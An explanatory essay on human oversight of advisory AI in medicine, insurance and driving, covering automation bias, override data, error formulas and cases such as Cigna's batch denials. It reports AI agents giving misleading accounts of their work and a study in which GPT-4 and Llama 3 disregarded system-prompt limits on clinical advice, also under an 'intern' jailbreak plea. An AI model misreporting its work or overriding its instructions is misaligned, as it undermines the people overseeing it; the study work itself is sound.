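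Later work suggests a better way to combine human and AI judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models did better than people or models alone, because they made different mistakes that cancelled out. The researchers pooled diagnoses that people and models had made separately. In an ordinary advisory system, the user sees the AI's answer before deciding, and a user who follows it no longer contributes an independent judgement.

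### Overrides and alert fatigue

Much of the field data comes from hospital prescribing systems because they record how doctors respond to each warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors who see many unhelpful warnings may start to dismiss every warning, which is known as alert fatigue.

Doctors can override correct warnings, so an override rate doesn't measure how often they catch wrong ones. Someone has to review the cases to find out. Nanji and colleagues (2014) did this for US outpatient prescribing, where clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The 53% would therefore be poor evidence for a vendor's claim that doctors think for themselves, because many of those doctors were rejecting good advice.

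Field data on doctors accepting wrong advice are scarcer, because someone has to discover the error first. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% involved unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They caught about three in four errors, a higher rate than in most of the experiments. The computer's reading is also well suited to checking, because the doctor can look at the same trace.

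### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Of the factors that may help people catch wrong advice, expertise in the task has the most support. The mammography, aneurysm and wound experiments support it, and *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants. But experts often need the advice least. Yu and colleagues found no significant benefit for blood specialists, and Kücking and colleagues point out that the non-specialists who could gain most from decision support are also the most likely to follow its mistakes. A hospital that buys a tool to make up for a shortage of specialists will have few people who can check its advice.

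Expertise can also fade with AI use. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls this the clearest real-world example of such a decline. The evidence is a single before-and-after study, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

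The time available matters relative to how long a check takes. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. Van Zyl and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* list time pressure as a cause of automation bias, although none of the main experiments here compared short and long deadlines. Extra time doesn't guarantee a proper check. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and radiologists with the five-item list still followed most of its wrong first choices.

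People who commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Liu and colleagues describe a method for supervising trainees that works this way. But answering first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions significantly improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had minimal benefit afterwards. A rule requiring users to judge first would probably reduce both the harm and the benefit of the software.

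Errors are much more common in most of these experiments than in a good product. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their main set, and the wound and ChatGPT experiments used 50%. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Medical reader studies can also make targets more common than they are in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas the Swedish trial found about five or six cancers per 1,000 women.

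Long experience of good advice may reduce vigilance further. Kücking and colleagues cite a study outside health care in which high reliability and long use increased trust and worsened performance. But an experiment described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* found that it made no difference whether physicians saw correct or incorrect suggestions first. A short series of cases may not build the trust that develops over months. If so, people catch wrong advice from reliable products less often than laboratory results suggest, although clinicians treating real patients may also take more care than volunteers in a simulation.

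Workload is harder to study in a laboratory. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant seemed to help less when physicians had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could have been chance. Workload also depends largely on how an organisation uses the time it saves. A hospital that cut its mammogram reading by 44% could have radiologists spend longer on the difficult images, or it could give each of them more images, which would probably lower the catch rate.

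## Whether advice is less risky than action

Legislators and regulators seldom spell out the whole argument for regulating decision support more lightly than software that acts. It needs five premises:

1. A person reviews each recommendation before it takes effect.
2. That person can recognise errors.
3. They have the time and authority to refuse.
4. Their review prevents enough harm to justify less testing of the software.
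5. Someone remains accountable when things go wrong.

If any of the first three fails, the review is nominal and prevents little. A court can still hold the reviewer accountable, even if the reviewer never had a real chance to catch the mistake.

### A person reviews each recommendation

Advice is often less risky than action when software suggests a prescription or reads a scan, because it produces one result and nothing happens until a doctor responds. Even an inattentive doctor sees each item once. A recruiter who rejects 950 applicants with one click doesn't provide that check, although an employer could fix this by having the software release applications one at a time.

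AI agents are a harder case because they carry out a task in many steps, choosing tools and changing plans along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce these steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. To follow an agent, a user has to read its reasoning, see which tools it picks and what inputs it gives them, and keep track of the plan. Many agents also ask for permission as they work, and users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

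Suppose an agent takes 300 steps in ten minutes. A user who reviews them all has two seconds for each. If every step had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of such tasks would contain at least one error, and usually only one.

Reviewing only the finished work is quicker but misses errors, and agents' accounts of what they did are sometimes misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what the agent would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

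A developer could reply that few of the 300 steps matter. An agent can read files freely and stop only before it sends money or deletes a database, and a user can take five interruptions more seriously than 300. This is good design, similar to the "points of friction" that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But it weakens the argument for lighter rules, which assumes that a person reviews the software's output before it takes effect. The other 295 steps take effect without review, so the software is acting on its own in those steps, and the developer should have to show that it does so safely.

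### The reviewer can recognise errors

Reviewers often have information that the software lacks. A nurse can touch the wound, and a social worker may have met the family. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), although critical of such oversight, cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. In the experiments on wrong advice, people caught between a fifth and three-quarters of the errors, which supports a weaker version of the premise.

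Expertise is less of a safeguard when the software does the task better than the expert. Microsoft published an example in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, named the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

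*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model that has the case file reveals only the findings requested. If the published case doesn't mention a test, this model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis.

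MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The underlying model alone focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted swallowing it.

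The 2026 study compares physicians and software working separately, so its scores don't show how well physicians would check the system's answers. At the rates it reports, a physician who always substituted their own diagnosis in 100 complex cases would replace at least 47 correct answers with wrong ones and correct at most 17 wrong ones. Sensible physicians don't work that way, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Once someone has suggested hand sanitizer, for example, a laboratory test can settle the question.

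Green is more pessimistic and draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Organisations adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which Green considers harder than doing the original task. Who is right probably depends on whether a decisive check exists, such as a blood test that can confirm a poisoning within hours. A social worker has no such check on a two-year prediction before acting on it.

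Microsoft's cases may also exaggerate the gap that would exist in an ordinary clinic. Journals choose such cases for their difficulty. The 2025 set contained no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital could call in specialists. EconoTimes notes that the simulations did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans a hospital study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

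Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how they graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. R&D World reports that at check-in, OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or close diagnosis 67% of the time, more than 10% better than two physicians with the same information. The lead was largest then, when a reviewer would also have had the least evidence to check the model against, and later shrank to between 2% and 10%.

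eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* cites Peter Brodeur, one of the study's lead authors, as pointing out that a model can name the right diagnosis and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. A physician who can't match the model's diagnoses might well catch that mistake, so a reviewer can be useful for checking the suggested tests but nearly useless for checking the diagnosis.

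*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better models may lead to worse outcomes, based on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was stronger than the person. The inference goes too far, because a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still improve as the AI improves. But the benefit of adding a reviewer shrinks as the software improves, and eventually the reviewer may do more harm than good.

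### The reviewer has the time and authority to refuse

Authority is the easier of the two to provide. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal courts, encourages staff to use their professional judgement and override the score when appropriate. Doctors can decline a suggestion without asking anyone.

Time is harder because the developer can tell users to review every result, but the hospital decides how many results each doctor gets per shift. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists insufficient reaction time as one way to lose it. By that standard, a doctor who can reject any result but has only ten seconds to decide has little control over the outcome.

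People can also use their authority badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. Green also cites evidence that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. A judge may reasonably consider facts that the score omits, so departing from the advice isn't necessarily a mistake, but that is a weaker defence of racial disparities among defendants with the same score.

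Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a rule Green considers worth evaluating. The rule would probably prevent some careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding, so staff might accept more wrong recommendations.

### Review prevents enough harm

A simple formula shows what this premise requires:

wrong outcomes = N × [e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × r]

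N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, d the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and r the share of good ones that they override. The first term inside the brackets covers bad advice that reviewers miss, and the second covers good advice that they override.

Suppose a tool makes 100,000 recommendations and 2% are wrong. Reviewers might catch 19.8% of the errors, as inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, or 45.5%, as very experienced ones did. For comparison, suppose testing has reduced an autonomous system's error rate to 0.5%.

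| Arrangement | Bad advice that gets through | Good advice overridden | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, d = 19.8%, r = 0 | 1,604 | 0 | 1,604 |
| Advisory, d = 45.5%, r = 0 | 1,090 | 0 | 1,090 |
| Advisory, d = 45.5%, r = 0.5% | 1,090 | 490 | 1,580 |
| Autonomous, 0.5% error | 500 | None | 500 |

If reviewers never reject good advice, they must catch more than 75% of errors to do better than the autonomous system, and 75% is about the highest catch rate in the studies of wrong advice. If they also override 0.5% of the good recommendations, the threshold rises to 99.5%, because the overrides alone cause 490 wrong outcomes. If they override more than about 0.51%, they cannot do better than the autonomous system even by catching every error.

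A defender of the exemption can object that this comparison gives the autonomous system better software. If both systems made errors 2% of the time, the autonomous one would produce 2,000 wrong outcomes, and very experienced reviewers would prevent 910 of them. The reviewers would do more harm than good only if they wrongly overrode more than 0.93% of the good recommendations. So advice is less risky than action when the software is the same and reviewers rarely reject good advice. The limit on wrong overrides falls as the software improves, to 0.23% at an error rate of 0.5%.

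But an exemption spares the developer some testing, so the software is unlikely to be equally good. The disagreement is mainly about how much worse it would be. The 0.5% in the example is an assumption. If testing cut errors only from 2% to 1.2%, the autonomous system would cause 1,200 wrong outcomes, and the untested tool with very experienced reviewers would cause slightly fewer, as long as the reviewers almost never turned correct advice into a wrong outcome. If the untested tool's real error rate were 5%, the same reviewers would let 2,725 errors through.

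A regulator needs e to make this calculation, but an exempt product doesn't have to go through the testing that would measure it. Independent figures for Epic's sepsis model came only after hospitals had adopted it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores severity, counting a late reminder and a fatal overdose as one wrong outcome each. This may undervalue review, because some of the worst mistakes are also the most obvious. A pharmacist who misses small dosing errors may still stop a dose that is ten times too high. But a plausible mistake can also kill, as in the hypothetical apixaban case, where the wrong dose was one doctors prescribe every day.

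Reviewers might catch nearly all of the software's errors in easy cases and almost none in cases that are hard for both them and the software, so a hospital with harder cases would catch a smaller share of errors than the average suggests. Doctors who work separately make different mistakes, but every copy of a program makes the same ones, so a fault in a widely used tool can affect many hospitals before anyone recognises the pattern.

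Software makes advice easier to get, so people ask for more of it. If use triples, so does the number of wrong outcomes, even though the error rate and each user's experience of the tool stay the same. More people also benefit, which a count of wrong outcomes leaves out.

The formula covers only recommendations, so it leaves out dangers the software fails to flag, unless an analyst counts the lack of a warning as advice that all is well.

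For anyone defending an exemption, the most important omission is the harm of having no tool. If professionals working alone were wrong in 3% of 100,000 cases a year, there would be 3,000 wrong outcomes. Even the untested tool with inexperienced reviewers, at 1,604 wrong outcomes, would be a big improvement.

If testing took a year, those users would suffer 1,396 extra wrong outcomes while they waited. The tested system would then prevent 1,104 a year compared with the untested one, so it would take about 15 months of use to make up for the wait. With very experienced reviewers, it would take more than three years. These figures assume that nobody improves the untested tool in the meantime. Even so, an exemption seems easiest to defend where the reviewers are experts, the alternative is poor and testing would be slow.

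### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Green's second objection is that a rule requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. A score estimates how likely the defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

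Green considers this reasoning circular. Courts have no reason to use a score unless it may change some sentences, and in that case the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough to do so. In Green's view, an agency that doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it.

Green slightly overstates the dilemma. A score might prompt a judge to reread the file, find something important and change the sentence for that reason. The score would then have some influence on the decision without being its basis. But the court had no evidence that judges generally use scores this way, and a judge can't tell from a list of general warnings which scores are wrong.

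Green considers it an open empirical question to what extent better design could improve oversight, and doesn't want governments to remove human reviewers and let algorithms run alone. Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. The criticism therefore applies to rules that accept a human reviewer in place of evidence, such as the US exemption for clinical software, but applies much less to rules that require both.

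### Someone remains accountable

When a licensed professional accepts a recommendation, an injured patient has someone to hold responsible. Without that professional, the patient might have to prove a defect in software that nobody outside the company can examine.

However, the person who is easiest to identify may have had little control over the result. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

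One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and relied on an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but it also found systemic problems and called for better control-room design.

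A wrongful arrest in Detroit is a closer parallel to advisory software. Police arrested a Black man based on an incorrect facial recognition match. According to Green, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators for how they had used it. Detroit's police chief also said the software had not failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Green assigns more responsibility to the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy the system.

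Blaming operators can be fair. Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the Three Mile Island accident and made it worse, and the Detroit investigators could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. If only developers were liable, reviewers would also have less reason to check. Courts can divide liability according to how much control each party had, so blaming one person doesn't have to excuse another.

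The law doesn't always divide responsibility that way. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though the company settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Legislators can also write the imbalance into the rules. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues think that exclusion gives companies an incentive to claim that a human was involved. If only the reviewer is liable, the developer has less reason to spend money on reducing the software's error rate, even though the developer is usually best placed to reduce it.

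## How the advisory label is gamed

A company games an advisory label when it keeps the label without meeting the conditions that justify it. For example, doctors may sign off on the product's recommendations without reading them, or the company's advertising may promise that the product needs no supervision. The company still has lighter legal duties, even though nobody is doing the checking that the law assumes.

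Designing a product to qualify for lighter rules is gaming only if it changes how the product appears without changing what it does or how it is used. A developer who removes the heart-signal analysis from a program and shows doctors the guideline behind each recommendation has made the program easier to check, as Congress intended. Padding a list with options no doctor would choose changes only the appearance, as does splitting a hiring product into harmless-looking modules or telling New York City that an interview counted slightly more than the software's score when it didn't.

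Cases where staff come to rely on a tool without anyone planning it are harder to classify. A hospital may buy a tool as a second opinion, lose two specialists, and discover a year later that everyone simply follows it. The patients face the same risk as if someone had planned this. Managers can reasonably be said to be gaming the label once they know that review has become a formality and still call the tool advisory.

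### Medical review in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis). Software flags claims that don't match the list, and company doctors reject them in batches with an electronic signature. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

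That is about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent that time on proper five-minute reviews, they would have covered 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, about 40 hours of work at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared.

Cigna rejected one patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

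Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to refuse. His defense has some merit, because a fixed list treats everyone alike and a doctor who read every file might reach the same answer in most cases. But then Cigna makes its decision when it puts a procedure on the list. In 2014 its staff considered adding a test for nerve damage and estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna could defend that choice openly as a coverage rule, but a letter signed by a doctor gives patients the impression that someone considered their case.

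Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 may skip the next test. In court, Cigna has called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

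The litigation has moved slowly since patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. But it accepted Cigna's evidence that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PXDX, so those three could not sue over Cigna's use of the algorithm. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for the unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and the court had set the trial for November 2027, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). A similar suit is under way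 in Connecticut. Neither court has decided whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a medical review.

Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from leaving denials on medical grounds to AI, and the licensed professional who decides must consider the patient's clinical history. The second requirement matters more, because if the law required only a doctor's approval, insurers could comply by having a doctor sign denials in batches.

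### When a forecast becomes a target

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns the stage before any doctor signs. The software forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with earlier ones in a database of about six million. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it to manage care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people.

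UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool". Care coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, use its forecast to prepare for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging help at home. They can approve further coverage but can't deny it. According to the company, only physicians issue denials, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast.

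In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours, but a forecast based on other people's recoveries will often be wrong by days. Employees who have to keep stays that close to the forecast aren't treating it as one input among several, although the target left more room for individual cases if it applied to an average over many patients.

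A tool usually becomes the default because agreeing with it is safe and disagreeing needs an explanation, even if overrides are allowed. Low staffing has the same effect, because following the software is faster. A hospital can slide into this without noticing, but a numerical target is a management decision. If the reporting on naviHealth is right, "drift" understates how deliberate the practice was there.

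UnitedHealth's own description also gives the forecast some influence. Coordinators use it to help set the date of a patient's next review, when they either extend coverage or refer the case to a physician, who may end coverage. A forecast of 18 days could therefore bring a patient up for possible denial sooner than a forecast of 30, even if the physician never sees the forecast. The company answers that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. The coordinators' performance reviews should help show whether they do.

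The most quoted evidence against nH Predict, a "90% error rate" often repeated in news reports and social media posts, is weaker than it sounds. Potter explains that the figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be generalized to denials that weren't appealed. Such a high rate isn't very unusual either. Across Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior approval, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers' first decisions therefore often seem to be poor, with or without this software.

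A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase may not be due to the software alone, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with it. The rate also covers rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict.

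The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, filed in November 2023, is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company may therefore be contractually bound by the advisory label.

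The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's goals, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce coordinators' evaluations and disciplinary records and the files of its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. It objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that argument for later. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the class certification motion and a trial-ready date in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended an expert deadline in September and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Humana, another large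 insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

### Tesla's supervising driver

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes by itself, so it isn't advisory in the ordinary sense, but its legal position rests on the similar claim that a human driver supervises it and remains in charge. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to get a permit and report collisions. These rules don't cover cars whose systems need a driver to monitor them constantly, and in 2020 Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its Full Self-Driving software was such a system.

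However, Tesla advertised the features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its website described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In July 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading customers. In its defense, Tesla cited its disclaimers that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. It also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case infringed its freedom of speech.

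After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025, but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla responded that no customer had come forward with a complaint. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving, and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

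California's DMV made Tesla change its advertising to fit the label, and the cars stayed outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, advertising can instead change a product's classification. California's remedy makes sense here because treating the cars as autonomous would have meant accepting claims that the DMV considered false. But better wording does little for a driver who has stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. The agency could not show how many of those drivers the name had misled.

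Some health apps contradict their own disclaimers more openly. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a phone app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated five million downloads. New users see a notice that the app is no substitute for professional medical advice, but they can then consult an "AI Doctor", a GPT-4 chatbot that introduces itself as a specialist, such as a cardiologist. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, without mentioning a possible blood clot in the lungs. Freyer and colleagues consider the app a medical device because of the medical purpose it claims, but it had no approval as one in the EU or the US. The US exemption for decision support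 doesn't cover apps for patients.

### Language models that outrun their instructions

A developer can also write the advisory label into the software's instructions, but the software may not follow them. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this on the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Their prompt told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it should support a professional's judgement and never give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

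The researchers set up five clinical scenarios. In each, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as sepsis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They then tried a jailbreak, a message designed to get round a model's restrictions, in which the user pleaded that they were only an intern and didn't know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, so each percentage below is based on 25 answers.

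| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The jailbreak was unnecessary, since the plain request produced more violations. Llama 3 had no recorded violations on preventive care, but in four of its 25 answers it began to give device-like advice, then replaced the text with a refusal.

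A model can break the instruction without harming a patient. Much of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose, and a model that withheld it would be worse. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous an assessment of Llama 3's advice, which by their own account included aspirin for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it, and it treats neither of the other two.

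Neither company had marketed these models as exempt clinical software, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta gamed the advisory label. It is more of a problem for a developer who builds a clinical product on such a model and relies on a prompt to keep it exempt. If that developer never tests the prompt, or tests it and ignores the result, the exemption depends on an instruction that may not work.

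When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. FDA has not settled whether such a statement keeps a general-purpose chatbot outside device law. The emergency answers in the experiment would still fail FDA's criteria after the January 2026 revision. However, both models tested are more than two years old, so applying the percentages to products now on sale would require repeating the test on current models.

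### Humanwashing and who gains from it

Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", after greenwashing, when a company uses a phrase like "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light and leaves out the drawbacks. They trace "human in the loop" to remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a person and the person sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no return path of that kind, so a clerk who approves the refusal of a benefit claim isn't steering the system.

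One proposed test for humanwashing is to ask what effect the human reviewer has on decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it. Under this test, humanwashing is likely if the reviewer has no evident effect. Any buyer or regulator could usefully ask this, but the answer can't establish bad faith, because many organisations have never measured what their reviewers do.

The advisory label attracts developers mainly because it brings lighter regulation and less liability. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how a company can use the human's presence as legal protection. After an accident, the company can argue that the user's error caused the harm, and its contracts can require customers to supervise AI they have no way to understand. The protection sometimes fails. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using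 Autopilot had looked away to find a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

The organisation that uses the software gains mostly by saving on labour. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor examine it. When a test was cheap, it had cost Cigna less to pay the claim than to deny it. Batch signatures removed the cost of review, and Muney believes PXDX has saved billions of dollars. The developer may gain nothing and may even object, as when a recruiter uses a ranking tool to reject people without reading their applications.

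Regulators also benefit, because a requirement for human review is quick to write, needs no testing laboratory, and lets an agency assure the public that people remain in charge. Checking whether the review happens is expensive and may reveal a problem that the agency then has to fix. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade when a reporter described it to Maryland's insurance officials, who said it raised "some red flags".

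### Signs of gaming

Each pattern leaves different traces, mostly in records that the company already keeps.

| Pattern | What to examine | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | Time per case, and whether the reviewer opened the file | Less time than it takes to read the record | The reviewer studied the case elsewhere |
| Contradictory marketing | Product names, advertisements and sales demonstrations, set beside the instructions | Promised savings that leave no time for review | An advertisement for a different version |
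| Behaviour outside the label | Answers to requests that the label excludes | Output of a kind the developer has ruled out | A rare fault that the developer is fixing |
| Drift in use | Override rates over time, staff targets and penalties | Overrides fall while the software's error rate stays the same | Staff now reject less good advice |

Review times are the easiest evidence to obtain. Extremely short times are conclusive, because no doctor can complete a medical review in 1.2 seconds. Times in the middle of the range are much weaker evidence, because an experienced radiologist may need only moments for a normal image. Companies can also manipulate review times. If an inspector looks for reviews under 30 seconds, a company can disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds while the reviewer does something else.

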